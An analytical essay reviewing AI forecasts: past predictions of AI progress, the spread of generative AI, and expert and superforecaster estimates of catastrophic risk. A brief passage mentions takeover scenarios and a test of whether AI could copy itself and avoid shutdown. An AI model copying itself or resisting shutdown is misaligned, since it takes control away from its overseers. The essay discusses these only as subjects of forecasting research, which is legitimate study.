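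Todd concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, and its misses include company leaders' claims that AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce or outsmart every person by 2025. These verdicts look harsher than Todd's but fit his rule, because a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as wrong when judged against a fixed date.

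This ranking shouldn't count for much yet. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would continue. It did, so everyone who had expected that looked accurate. If the trend had faded, the same people would have been too optimistic on nearly every question.

### Mistaking a curve for a straight line

Todd also blames a mistake about scale. When a score grows by a steady percentage, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%.

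Suppose a benchmark score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who reads this as a straight line adds two points a year. Someone who reads it as steady doubling multiplies by two, but that soon gives scores above 100%. A common way round this is to work with the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

odds = *s* / (1 − *s*)

A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by about 2.04. If the odds grow by that factor every year, the score almost doubles each year at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

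| Year | Two points a year | Doubling | Odds growing by a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | Impossible | 60% |
| 7 | 16% | Impossible | 75% |

The three forecasts differ by at most two points in year 2, so a forecaster who makes this mistake will hardly notice it at first. By year 7, the straight line is too low by a factor of almost five. A forecaster can't tell from two early scores which column is right. Scores may also stall long before 100% if the benchmark has a few very hard problems.

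This mistake doesn't explain every low forecast. The panel's experts expected the length of tasks to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, which means doubling about every seven months. They were assuming exponential growth, but at a slower rate than occurred. Todd admits to the same error, saying his early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one. A forecaster can see on a logarithmic scale that growth is exponential, but she still has to decide which part of the past to extend.

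### Two scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about each of the next five years. In 2025 he and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a more detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares earlier forecasts with events and finds that the technical claims held up much better than the political and cultural ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then to act as agents. He was also roughly right about the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for different ideologies, such as one for Christians. He has since said that he overestimated the propaganda and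 was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views.

The later scenario has a similar record so far. In it, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that AI came within three points of the scenario's target for computer use, a month after the target date. The test had changed, so the comparison is approximate.

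The scenario's own team, AI Futures Project, has graded it too. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the length of coding tasks AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as the team's model implied. It also discloses that the graph originally published contained an error, and that progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed. Readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what they were told, while 1.04 is a better guide to the model's accuracy.

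Todd cites the team's estimate that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event forecast for one year after publication would happen one to five months late, and one forecast for ten years after would happen one to four years late, even if the forecast had no other errors.

Nardo explains the pattern by arguing that people can forecast capabilities by extending trends on a logarithmic scale, but no such trend exists for how voters will react to an accident or whether the US and China will negotiate. This agrees with Wise's finding that people predicted technology better than its effects. However, the two kinds of claim overlap. Nardo's list of mostly technical successes includes companies shaping what chatbots say about their feelings, which is at least partly a cultural prediction. Neither scenario gave a probability for each claim. People are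 also examining "What 2026 Looks Like" today largely because it did well, and few would grade a forgotten scenario from 2021.

Even this team has changed its forecasts quickly, although in August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's dates had hardly moved. It also described serious weaknesses in forecasting from task length: nobody knows what task length would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, and people disagree about whether growth in task length will accelerate. Kokotajlo, the boldest of the team, then gave a 50% chance that by 2029 AI would be good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff.

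Three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the speed-up five months ahead of "AI 2027". All of them now expect AI to reach that point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It is good that they are willing to revise their forecasts, but a forecast that can move by more than a year within three months is a poor basis for a law that takes two years to write.

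### How little evidence covers ten years

Nearly all these results come from short-range forecasts. The tournament questions resolved so far looked up to three years ahead, the panel's about one, and "What 2026 Looks Like" five. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether forecasters of human-level AI are well calibrated. The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AI has reached human-level generality. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

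The best ten-year test of the 2016 survey is the probability respondents gave for reaching each milestone within ten years. Those forecasts came due in mid-2026, so neither Alexander nor the Rethink Priorities post could use them in 2023. A grader could now give all 32 a Brier score, but 32 questions leave plenty of room for luck. If each milestone had an independent 30% chance, about ten should come true, and anything from five to 14 would be unsurprising. The milestones also weren't independent, since a single chatbot met five of them on the day it came out.

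## Why the spread of generative AI was hard to anticipate

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI researchers estimated when a machine would be able to write a history essay or a simple program, but none of the milestones concerned how many people would use such a machine. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two years about two in five working-age Americans were using generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request.

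### How many people use it

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that 39.4% used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years, the earliest point with data, and the internet had reached 20% after two.

The comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues used the first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI and the IBM PC in August 1981 for PCs. For the internet, they used April 1995, when the US government let it carry commercial traffic. Generative AI's lead would have been smaller if they had dated it from 2020, when OpenAI began offering its GPT-3 model to developers. But GPT-3 was a tool for programmers, so November 2022 is the fairer starting point for comparing public use.

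The 39.4% was also too low. The survey asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes whether they used it. In August 2025 the researchers gave a random group of respondents a version that asked about use straight away. In that group 88.4% had heard of generative AI, compared with 79.6% of those asked in the original order. Bick and colleagues suggest that some people said "no" because they guessed it would spare them further questions. Correcting for this raises the August 2024 figure to 44.6%. Use reached 54.5% in August 2025, so it grew by about 10 percentage points in a year, rather than the 15 found by using the original figure.

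Growth has since slowed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, put use at 61.8% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey, put it at 60.8% in August, a fall within the margin of error for a survey of this size.

### Occasional use, daily use and use by companies

These percentages don't distinguish someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe from a programmer who works with one all day. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, found in November that 75% of American adults had used generative AI at some point and 30% used it every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of adults used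 it in May 2026, about 15% of adults were daily users, half of CCIA's figure. CCIA has a reason to prefer high numbers, but the two surveys also covered different age groups and were six months apart.

Daily use seems to be rising. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it for personal activities fell from 51% to 38%.

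People have taken up generative AI faster outside work than at work. Vistage, a coaching company for executives, quotes figures from Bick and colleagues' survey in which use at work rose from 33.3% to 37.4% in the year to August 2025, while use outside work rose from 36% to more than 48%. By August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it featured in only 5.3% of all working hours. Other surveys' results differ partly because the questions were different. In February 2026, Gallup found that 50% of workers used AI of any kind, though only 13% did so daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In the same month, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of workers used chatbots for tasks at work.

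Figures for companies vary even more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using generative AI. That share of firms counts small and large firms equally. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives two higher figures. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the businesses in its records paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its customers are not a representative sample of all businesses.

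Bick and colleagues found that differences between large and small firms were far too small to explain the gap between the generative AI use reported by firms and by workers. They think many people use it in companies that haven't officially adopted it. In their 2024 data, employers encouraged 27% of workers to use generative AI, and 82.9% of those workers did, compared with 7.1% of the rest, so about four in five of those who used it at work had their employer's encouragement. Part of the gap may therefore also come from managers who encourage staff to use a chatbot but don't think of this as the company adopting AI.

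### What governments expected before ChatGPT

In 2021 ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, published a long-range assessment called *Global Trends 2040*. Its technology chapter predicts, in a section headed "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream", that by 2040 AI will benefit almost every aspect of life and people will work alongside machines in many jobs. The chapter also lists runaway AI among the threats to life on a global scale.

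Generative AI appears in the chapter mainly as a means of deception. ODNI warned three times about deepfakes or other synthetic media, which might help companies promote a story or might destabilise whole societies. It did not mention language models or chatbots. A chart of AI's development gives six examples of existing or expected systems: autopilots, antilock brakes, spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. These systems steer, sort or recognise things, but do not write. The only other category in the chart is AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, whose arrival ODNI called "unclear". A chatbot that does hundreds of tasks, some well and some badly, fits neither category.

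The chapter also has no forecast of AI use that anyone could score. ODNI gave no figure for how many people or companies would use AI, though it quoted an estimate of 64 billion connected devices by 2025 and thought biotechnology might affect 20% of the world economy by 2040.

In April 2021, the European Commission published the first draft of the EU's AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Commission called its definition of AI "future-proof". It wanted the law to intervene only where there was already cause for concern or where concern could "reasonably be anticipated in the near future".

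The Commission anticipated chatbots but thought they needed little regulation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, its draft placed them in a "limited risk" category, where the main duty was to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. The draft's first article, which the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reproduces for comment, provides for transparency rules on systems that generate images, audio or video, but does not include generated text in that list.

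This approach works best for systems with one purpose. A company might use the same chatbot to write a birthday message and to compare job applicants, and the second use could do far more harm. EU legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

Two documents can't show that every government was unprepared, and other scans may have done better. The officials who wrote these two knew about generative AI but misjudged its importance, which is a milder failure than overlooking it entirely. They worried about fake video, but a tool that most adults would use to write, search and get advice would have called for different preparations, for example in schools.

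### When a tool becomes worth using

Benchmark scores can rise steadily while the number of people who find a system useful jumps. Suppose a letter takes an hour to write by hand. An AI system drafts it almost instantly, but the writer needs 15 minutes to check the draft, and has to start from scratch if it is no good. If a draft is usable with probability *s*, the average time per letter in minutes is

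15 + 60(1 − *s*)

Suppose a writer needs an hour to write a letter herself and 15 minutes to check an AI system's draft, and has to write the letter herself whenever the draft is unusable. The system saves her time on average only if more than 25% of its drafts are usable. At 20%, it adds three minutes per letter, so a sensible writer ignores it. At 50%, it saves 15 minutes, and she may use it every day. A forecaster who correctly predicted the rise from 20% to 50% would still have needed to know how long people take to check a draft, which benchmarks don't measure.

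Learning to use generative AI also takes time. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that experienced users apply it to more tasks, and that people who use it at work are more likely to use it elsewhere. They suggest that workers first learn it for a task with an obvious benefit, after which each further task takes little effort to try. If so, finding one useful task can be enough to lead someone to use it for many others.

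A threshold of this kind makes a jump in use more likely, but it doesn't explain why the jump came when it did. OpenAI had offered developers a capable language model since 2020. According to Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, ChatGPT gave most users their first chance to try generative AI. It could do so because OpenAI added a chat window and let anyone use it for free. If the company had waited two years, or sold the model only to businesses, far fewer people would probably have been using generative AI in August 2024. A forecaster in 2021 had no trend from which to predict whether or when OpenAI would release a free chatbot.

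Radical Skeptics could cite OpenAI's release of a free chatbot as a small cause with a large effect, but the release probably affected when generative AI spread more than how widely it eventually spread. Other companies were building similar models, and one of them would probably have released a free chatbot before long. If that had taken several more years, a forecast that most adults would use such a tool by 2024 would have been wrong, but the same forecast for 2035 could still have been right.

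### Cheap to try, with misleading precedents

ChatGPT could spread quickly because by 2022 most people already owned a device they could try it on. Deming told the Harvard Gazette, in what he called "informed speculation", that computers and the internet were "base layers" for generative AI. Early PCs were bulky and expensive, and many homes didn't have one. The internet had needed a huge network of connections.

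The survey results fit this explanation. The first version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, found that generative AI and PCs had spread at similar rates at work, so generative AI's lead came from use at home, where cost and portability matter more. The journal version found that generative AI also led at work, but by less than it did overall.

Low cost also makes the comparison with PCs less impressive. Narayanan, quoted by Fortune (2024), pointed out that people who had spent thousands of dollars on an early PC were not using it just once a month. Someone can try a free chatbot in a spare minute and forget about it, so an equal share of users doesn't mean that people depend on the two technologies equally.

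A careful forecaster who started from a base rate in 2021 would have badly underestimated how quickly generative AI would spread. Bick and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 6% of US firms used advanced AI such as machine learning in 2017, and about 3% used AI for prediction between 2016 and 2018. If the forecaster had used the adoption of PCs and the internet instead, she might have expected about 20% of adults to use generative AI after two or three years, less than half the corrected figure for August 2024. Free consumer services, such as social networks, would have been a better comparison. But AI was then mostly something companies bought or built, and she would have had to guess that this was about to change.

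Even people who had watched generative AI spread could misjudge how widely it was used. Deming used to ask others to guess what his survey had found. His fellow academics tended to guess too low, and his students guessed too high, perhaps because each group was thinking of the people it knew.

### Questions that nobody combined

Before ChatGPT, several teams had produced "exposure scores", which predict the jobs and tasks that AI is most likely to affect. Bick, Blandin and colleagues checked a set of these scores, some from as early as 2018, against how workers actually use generative AI. Individual scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers used generative AI less than the scores implied, possibly because of rules about private data. Workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs often used it more.

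These scores concern which workers will use AI, and the researcher surveys concerned what AI could do and when. Forecasting diffusion would have required combining these with predictions about prices, products and habits, and each added prediction makes any particular outcome less likely. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had given a 30% chance that a chatbot would be good enough for everyday use by the end of 2022, a 40% chance that a company would release it free if so, and a 50% chance that two-fifths of adults would be using it within two years of that release. She would have given what happened a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5), even though none of her three estimates is unreasonable.

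Her first estimate might well have been lower, since even the researchers surveyed in mid-2022 underestimated what ChatGPT could do a few months later. Such errors help explain Wise's finding that people predict technology better than its effects, because a forecast of effects usually includes a forecast of the technology and adds more ways to be wrong.

### Why early figures don't reveal the ceiling

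Once a product is on sale, forecasters can extend the early figures. A standard tool for this is a model that Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published in 1969:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted the product, and 1 − *F* is the share who haven't yet. Those who haven't adopt at a rate of *p* + *qF*. The *p* term covers people who try the product on their own initiative, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The *qF* term covers people who copy existing users, so it grows as the product spreads. When *q* is much larger than *p*, as it is for many products, adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows again as fewer people are left to adopt.

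*F* is not a share of the whole population. If only 30% of people will ever want the product, then *F* = 0.5 means that 15% of the population has it. Call the ceiling *m* and the share of the population *A*, so that *A* = *mF*. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *pm* + (*q* − *p*)*A* − (*q*/*m*)*A*²

In the early years *A* is small and *A*² is tiny, so the first two terms account for nearly all the growth. Early data can therefore be used to estimate *pm*, but not *p* and *m* separately. At this stage, a product that a few people will try eagerly looks much like one that everybody will eventually want but few will try unprompted. The ceiling has a separate effect on growth only through the last term, which stays small until adoption is well on its way to the ceiling.

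If *p* is zero, the model gives a logistic curve. The table shows two such curves that start at 1% of the population and have the same growth rate, *q* = 1 per year. One levels off at 30% and the other at 90%.

| Years after start | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 6 | 28.0% | 73.7% |

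A very large survey might detect the difference between 6.1% and 6.9% in year 2. But the forecaster's task is much harder because she doesn't know the growth rate either. If the product with the 30% ceiling grew at a rate of 1.08 instead of 1, it would also reach 6.9% after two years, and the two curves would stay within about 0.1 points of each other until then. Four years later they would be 45 points apart.

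The ceiling on generative AI use is still hard to estimate, although well over half of working-age Americans use it. The share was 44.6% in August 2024, 54.5% in August 2025 and 60.8% in August 2026. The yearly gain fell from 9.9 points to 6.3, and a logistic curve through the three figures levels off at about 68%. However, chance can move the result of a 5,000-person survey by about 1.4 points in either direction. If the true figure for 2026 was 62.2%, the ceiling rises to about 76%. If the true figure for 2025 was also 53.1%, the ceiling exceeds 100%, so the curve can't rule out that everyone will eventually use generative AI.

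The Bass model also assumes a fixed number of possible users, whereas a chatbot that can speak, read documents and operate a computer has more possible users than one that only writes. It assumes that nobody stops using the product. The model starts at the product's launch, so officials could not have used it in 2021.

### Fast adoption and small effects

Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread through the economy slowly because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. In October 2024, when surveys already showed that about two in five adults used generative AI, Narayanan called this "a glacial pace of adoption" compared with what enthusiasts had predicted after ChatGPT came out.

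Several forecasts since then have turned out too low. Todd reports that most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion in July. Even "AI 2027", which describes unusually fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

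Revenue is in one way better evidence than surveys, since customers have to think a product is worth the price. But a few industries that use AI very heavily could account for most of it, so revenue can grow quickly while the typical office changes little. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high, in which case not every revenue forecast will have been too low.

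Forecasters predicted AI's effects on the wider economy more accurately. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that most firms in its region expect AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the following year, and that those using it have mostly produced more with the same staff.

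Many people can use AI with little effect on GDP because it saves only a small share of total working hours. In August 2026, workers reported time savings equal to 2.1% of all working hours, up from 1.4% in late 2024. If they spent all the saved time on equally productive work, output would be about 2% higher than without generative AI. Over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that averages a little over half a percentage point a year, which ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide.

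The true gain may be smaller still. Saving 2.1% of working hours by using generative AI for 5.3% of them means that each hour of use saves about 24 minutes, a 40% productivity gain on those tasks. The median gain in five randomised studies that Bick and colleagues cited in 2024 was 25%, which would reduce the total saving to about 1.3% of working hours. Those studies used older tools, so the difference may partly reflect improvements in the tools, but workers may also overestimate how much time they save.

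The slow-diffusion view is most accurate about depth of use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but more than 70% do so in only one occupation in six, and no single task reaches 70%. The share of work done with AI may even have stopped rising. Todd puts it at 5.7% at the end of 2025, slightly above the 5.3% of working hours in the August 2026 survey. He counts tasks rather than hours, so the figures may not be comparable, but if they are, his forecast of 12% by 2027 now looks too high.

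Executives don't expect a surge either. Between May and July 2026, senior managers in seven countries reported their expectations for the next three years in surveys that the Stanford lab tracks. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some, and in most of the countries firms expected to use generative AI less. These are also forecasts, made by people with no record of predicting AI, but the managers do know their own plans.

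Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore more accurate about the economy than about the public. Companies are changing slowly, even though 60% of adults started using generative AI in under four years. But supporters can cite GDP and critics can cite user numbers, so both can claim to be right. They could settle more of the argument by betting in advance, as Tetlock and colleagues suggested to Skeptics and Meliorists. For example, someone who expects slow diffusion might predict that people will still use AI in less than 15% of working hours in 2030, and someone who disagrees might predict more than 30%.

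The spread of generative AI depends partly on why people with nearly identical jobs differ so much in whether they use it. If those who don't use it simply haven't learned how, use should deepen as they gain experience, even if the technology stops improving. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues find low use in work that involves care or safety, where someone is liable for mistakes, and in clerical jobs with strict rules on data. More practice won't remove those obstacles, and how quickly they ease will depend on employers, insurers and legislators.

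## Whether forecasts of rare and catastrophic risks can be trusted

No one has scored forecasts of the same kind as a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The closest scored forecasts are the 25-year forecasts of political risks that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. These appear to be the only risk forecasts scored over so long a period.

In each year, the researchers asked how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. They counted people who had specialised in a subject as experts on it and compared them with well-educated people who hadn't. The table gives average Brier scores over all three horizons.

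| Questions | Experts | Non-experts | Same base rate for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The nuclear experts outperformed non-experts mainly because they could tell likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones. Their calibration was almost the same, but their resolution was twice as high. They also raised fewer false alarms: when experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

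Border experts had no such advantage, although both groups beat the base rate. Their Brier scores also worsened by about 0.005 for each year added to the forecast horizon, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

### A result that depends on three countries

Only 13 people made forecasts in 1988, including four nuclear experts, and 34 did in 1997, including 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts. They spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, but they produced five "yes" outcomes over 25 years because both surveys asked about Pakistan and North Korea. Three of the five came from a single crisis in 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons and Pakistan tested in response. The statistical tests treat each country and time horizon as a separate case, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

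The researchers also chose the countries and borders themselves, and picked questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Skeptics can object that the experts won on easy questions, since any newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the experts still did better when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases. This is a good reply, but three countries is a small sample.

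The study's most serious weakness as evidence about AI risk is its answer scale. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, with instructions to round down to zero any chance closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought a country had a 4% chance of getting nuclear weapons gave the same answer as someone who thought it had one chance in a million. The study is therefore evidence that some experts can pick out the more likely cases when about one in eight comes true, but it can't show whether anyone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.1% risk, which is the kind of difference people disagree about with AI.

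### How yearly risks add up

A constant risk of 1% a year amounts to a 63.4% risk over a century. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others in effect average them and get 1%. Adding causes little error when the total is small. For a risk of 0.1% a year over 20 years, it gives 2%, and the correct figure is 1.98%.

Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters' estimates for different time periods were consistent with each other. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance within five years and expected the risk to stay constant should have given it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. On average, the forecasts differed from the correct figures by eight percentage points. Forecasters who started at 10% or more usually raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, and the nuclear experts made this mistake least.

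Forecasts of nuclear war show the same difference. In 1997 the researchers asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares each group's average answers with the averages its ten-year figure would imply if the yearly risk stayed constant.

| Horizon | Experts | Implied by experts' ten-year figure | Non-experts | Implied by non-experts' ten-year figure |
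|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' average forecasts are close to what a constant yearly risk of about 0.5% would produce. The non-experts' averages rise much too slowly to fit a constant risk, though the non-experts may have expected the danger to fade. Averages can also flatten like this when people disagree widely about the yearly risk, even if each person's arithmetic is correct.

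The nuclear experts also scored better on this question, but only because there was no nuclear war. Anyone who said "never" would have beaten both groups. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts, with 0.85 against 0.73.

Twenty-five years without nuclear war are weak evidence about the yearly risk. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for 25 years would still have been 28%. Someone who thought in 1997 that the risk was equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% a year should still have given the higher figure a 22% chance in 2022.

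### What the 2022 tournament found

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the worst risks and could give probabilities far below 10%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the median estimates for 2100, from all causes.

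| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general rather than about AI.

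The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final estimates came from unusually committed people.

Estimates of very small risks can depend heavily on whether people answer in odds or percentages. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants much less, since the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could change an estimate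 tenfold.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote to mostly anonymous teammates in comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

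### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, nine of them superforecasters. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. Eight weeks later, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

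The worried group and the skeptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They also mostly agreed about the technology, with both groups giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

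Participants then looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

An invented example shows why even a good question may do little to narrow a disagreement. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks the answer to the question has a 60% chance of being "yes". She would move to 22% after a "yes" and 17% after a "no". Weighted by their chances, these average 20%, as they must, because if she expected to end up lower, she should already have lowered her estimate. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives "yes" a 10% chance and would move to 0.3% after a "yes" and 0.1% after a "no". The gap between them starts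 at 19.9 points. A "no" would reduce it to 16.9, but a "yes" would widen it to 21.7 because the worried forecaster would move further than the skeptic.

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that period. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, which matters to governments because they would prepare very differently for a danger in 2045 than for one in 2450.

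One reader of the results reasoned that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people chosen for their accurate forecasts. This is reasonable if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasting distant catastrophes.

### Short-range skill and views on risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on 38 short-range questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates.

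Short-range skill could still be useful for judging long-range risk. The accuracy scores rest on only 38 questions, many of them related, so luck has a large effect on them. Suppose the correlation between true skill and lower estimates of risk is 0.4, and luck accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in scores. The measured correlation would then be only about 0.13, which would be hard to detect among 169 people. But for now, anyone who prefers the superforecasters' low estimates because of their past accuracy is assuming a link that didn't appear in the tournament results.

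Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more. This gives superforecasters a reason to reconsider their low estimates of risk, but only to the extent that those estimates depended on slow progress. Someone who expected powerful AI to be harmless could be wrong about how soon it would arrive without changing her view of the danger.

Skilled forecasters can also be very unsure of their own numbers. Samotsvety (2024), a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, published its members' estimates for events that might precede an existential catastrophe. One member reported wavering between 0.2% and 20% for one event and considered using the geometric average, which is 2%, whereas the ordinary average is about 10%.

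Another member of the team reasoned in steps, starting with a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. This member put the chance of AI causing a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI, at 70% if superintelligent AI came and 20% if it didn't. The overall chance is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. The steps help critics see what to dispute, but there is no record of past cases against which to check the 70%.

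### The expert panel's later estimates

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, again defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median estimates.

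| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, half the tournament experts' figure. The panel has different members, and the tournament included specialists in nuclear war and disease, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

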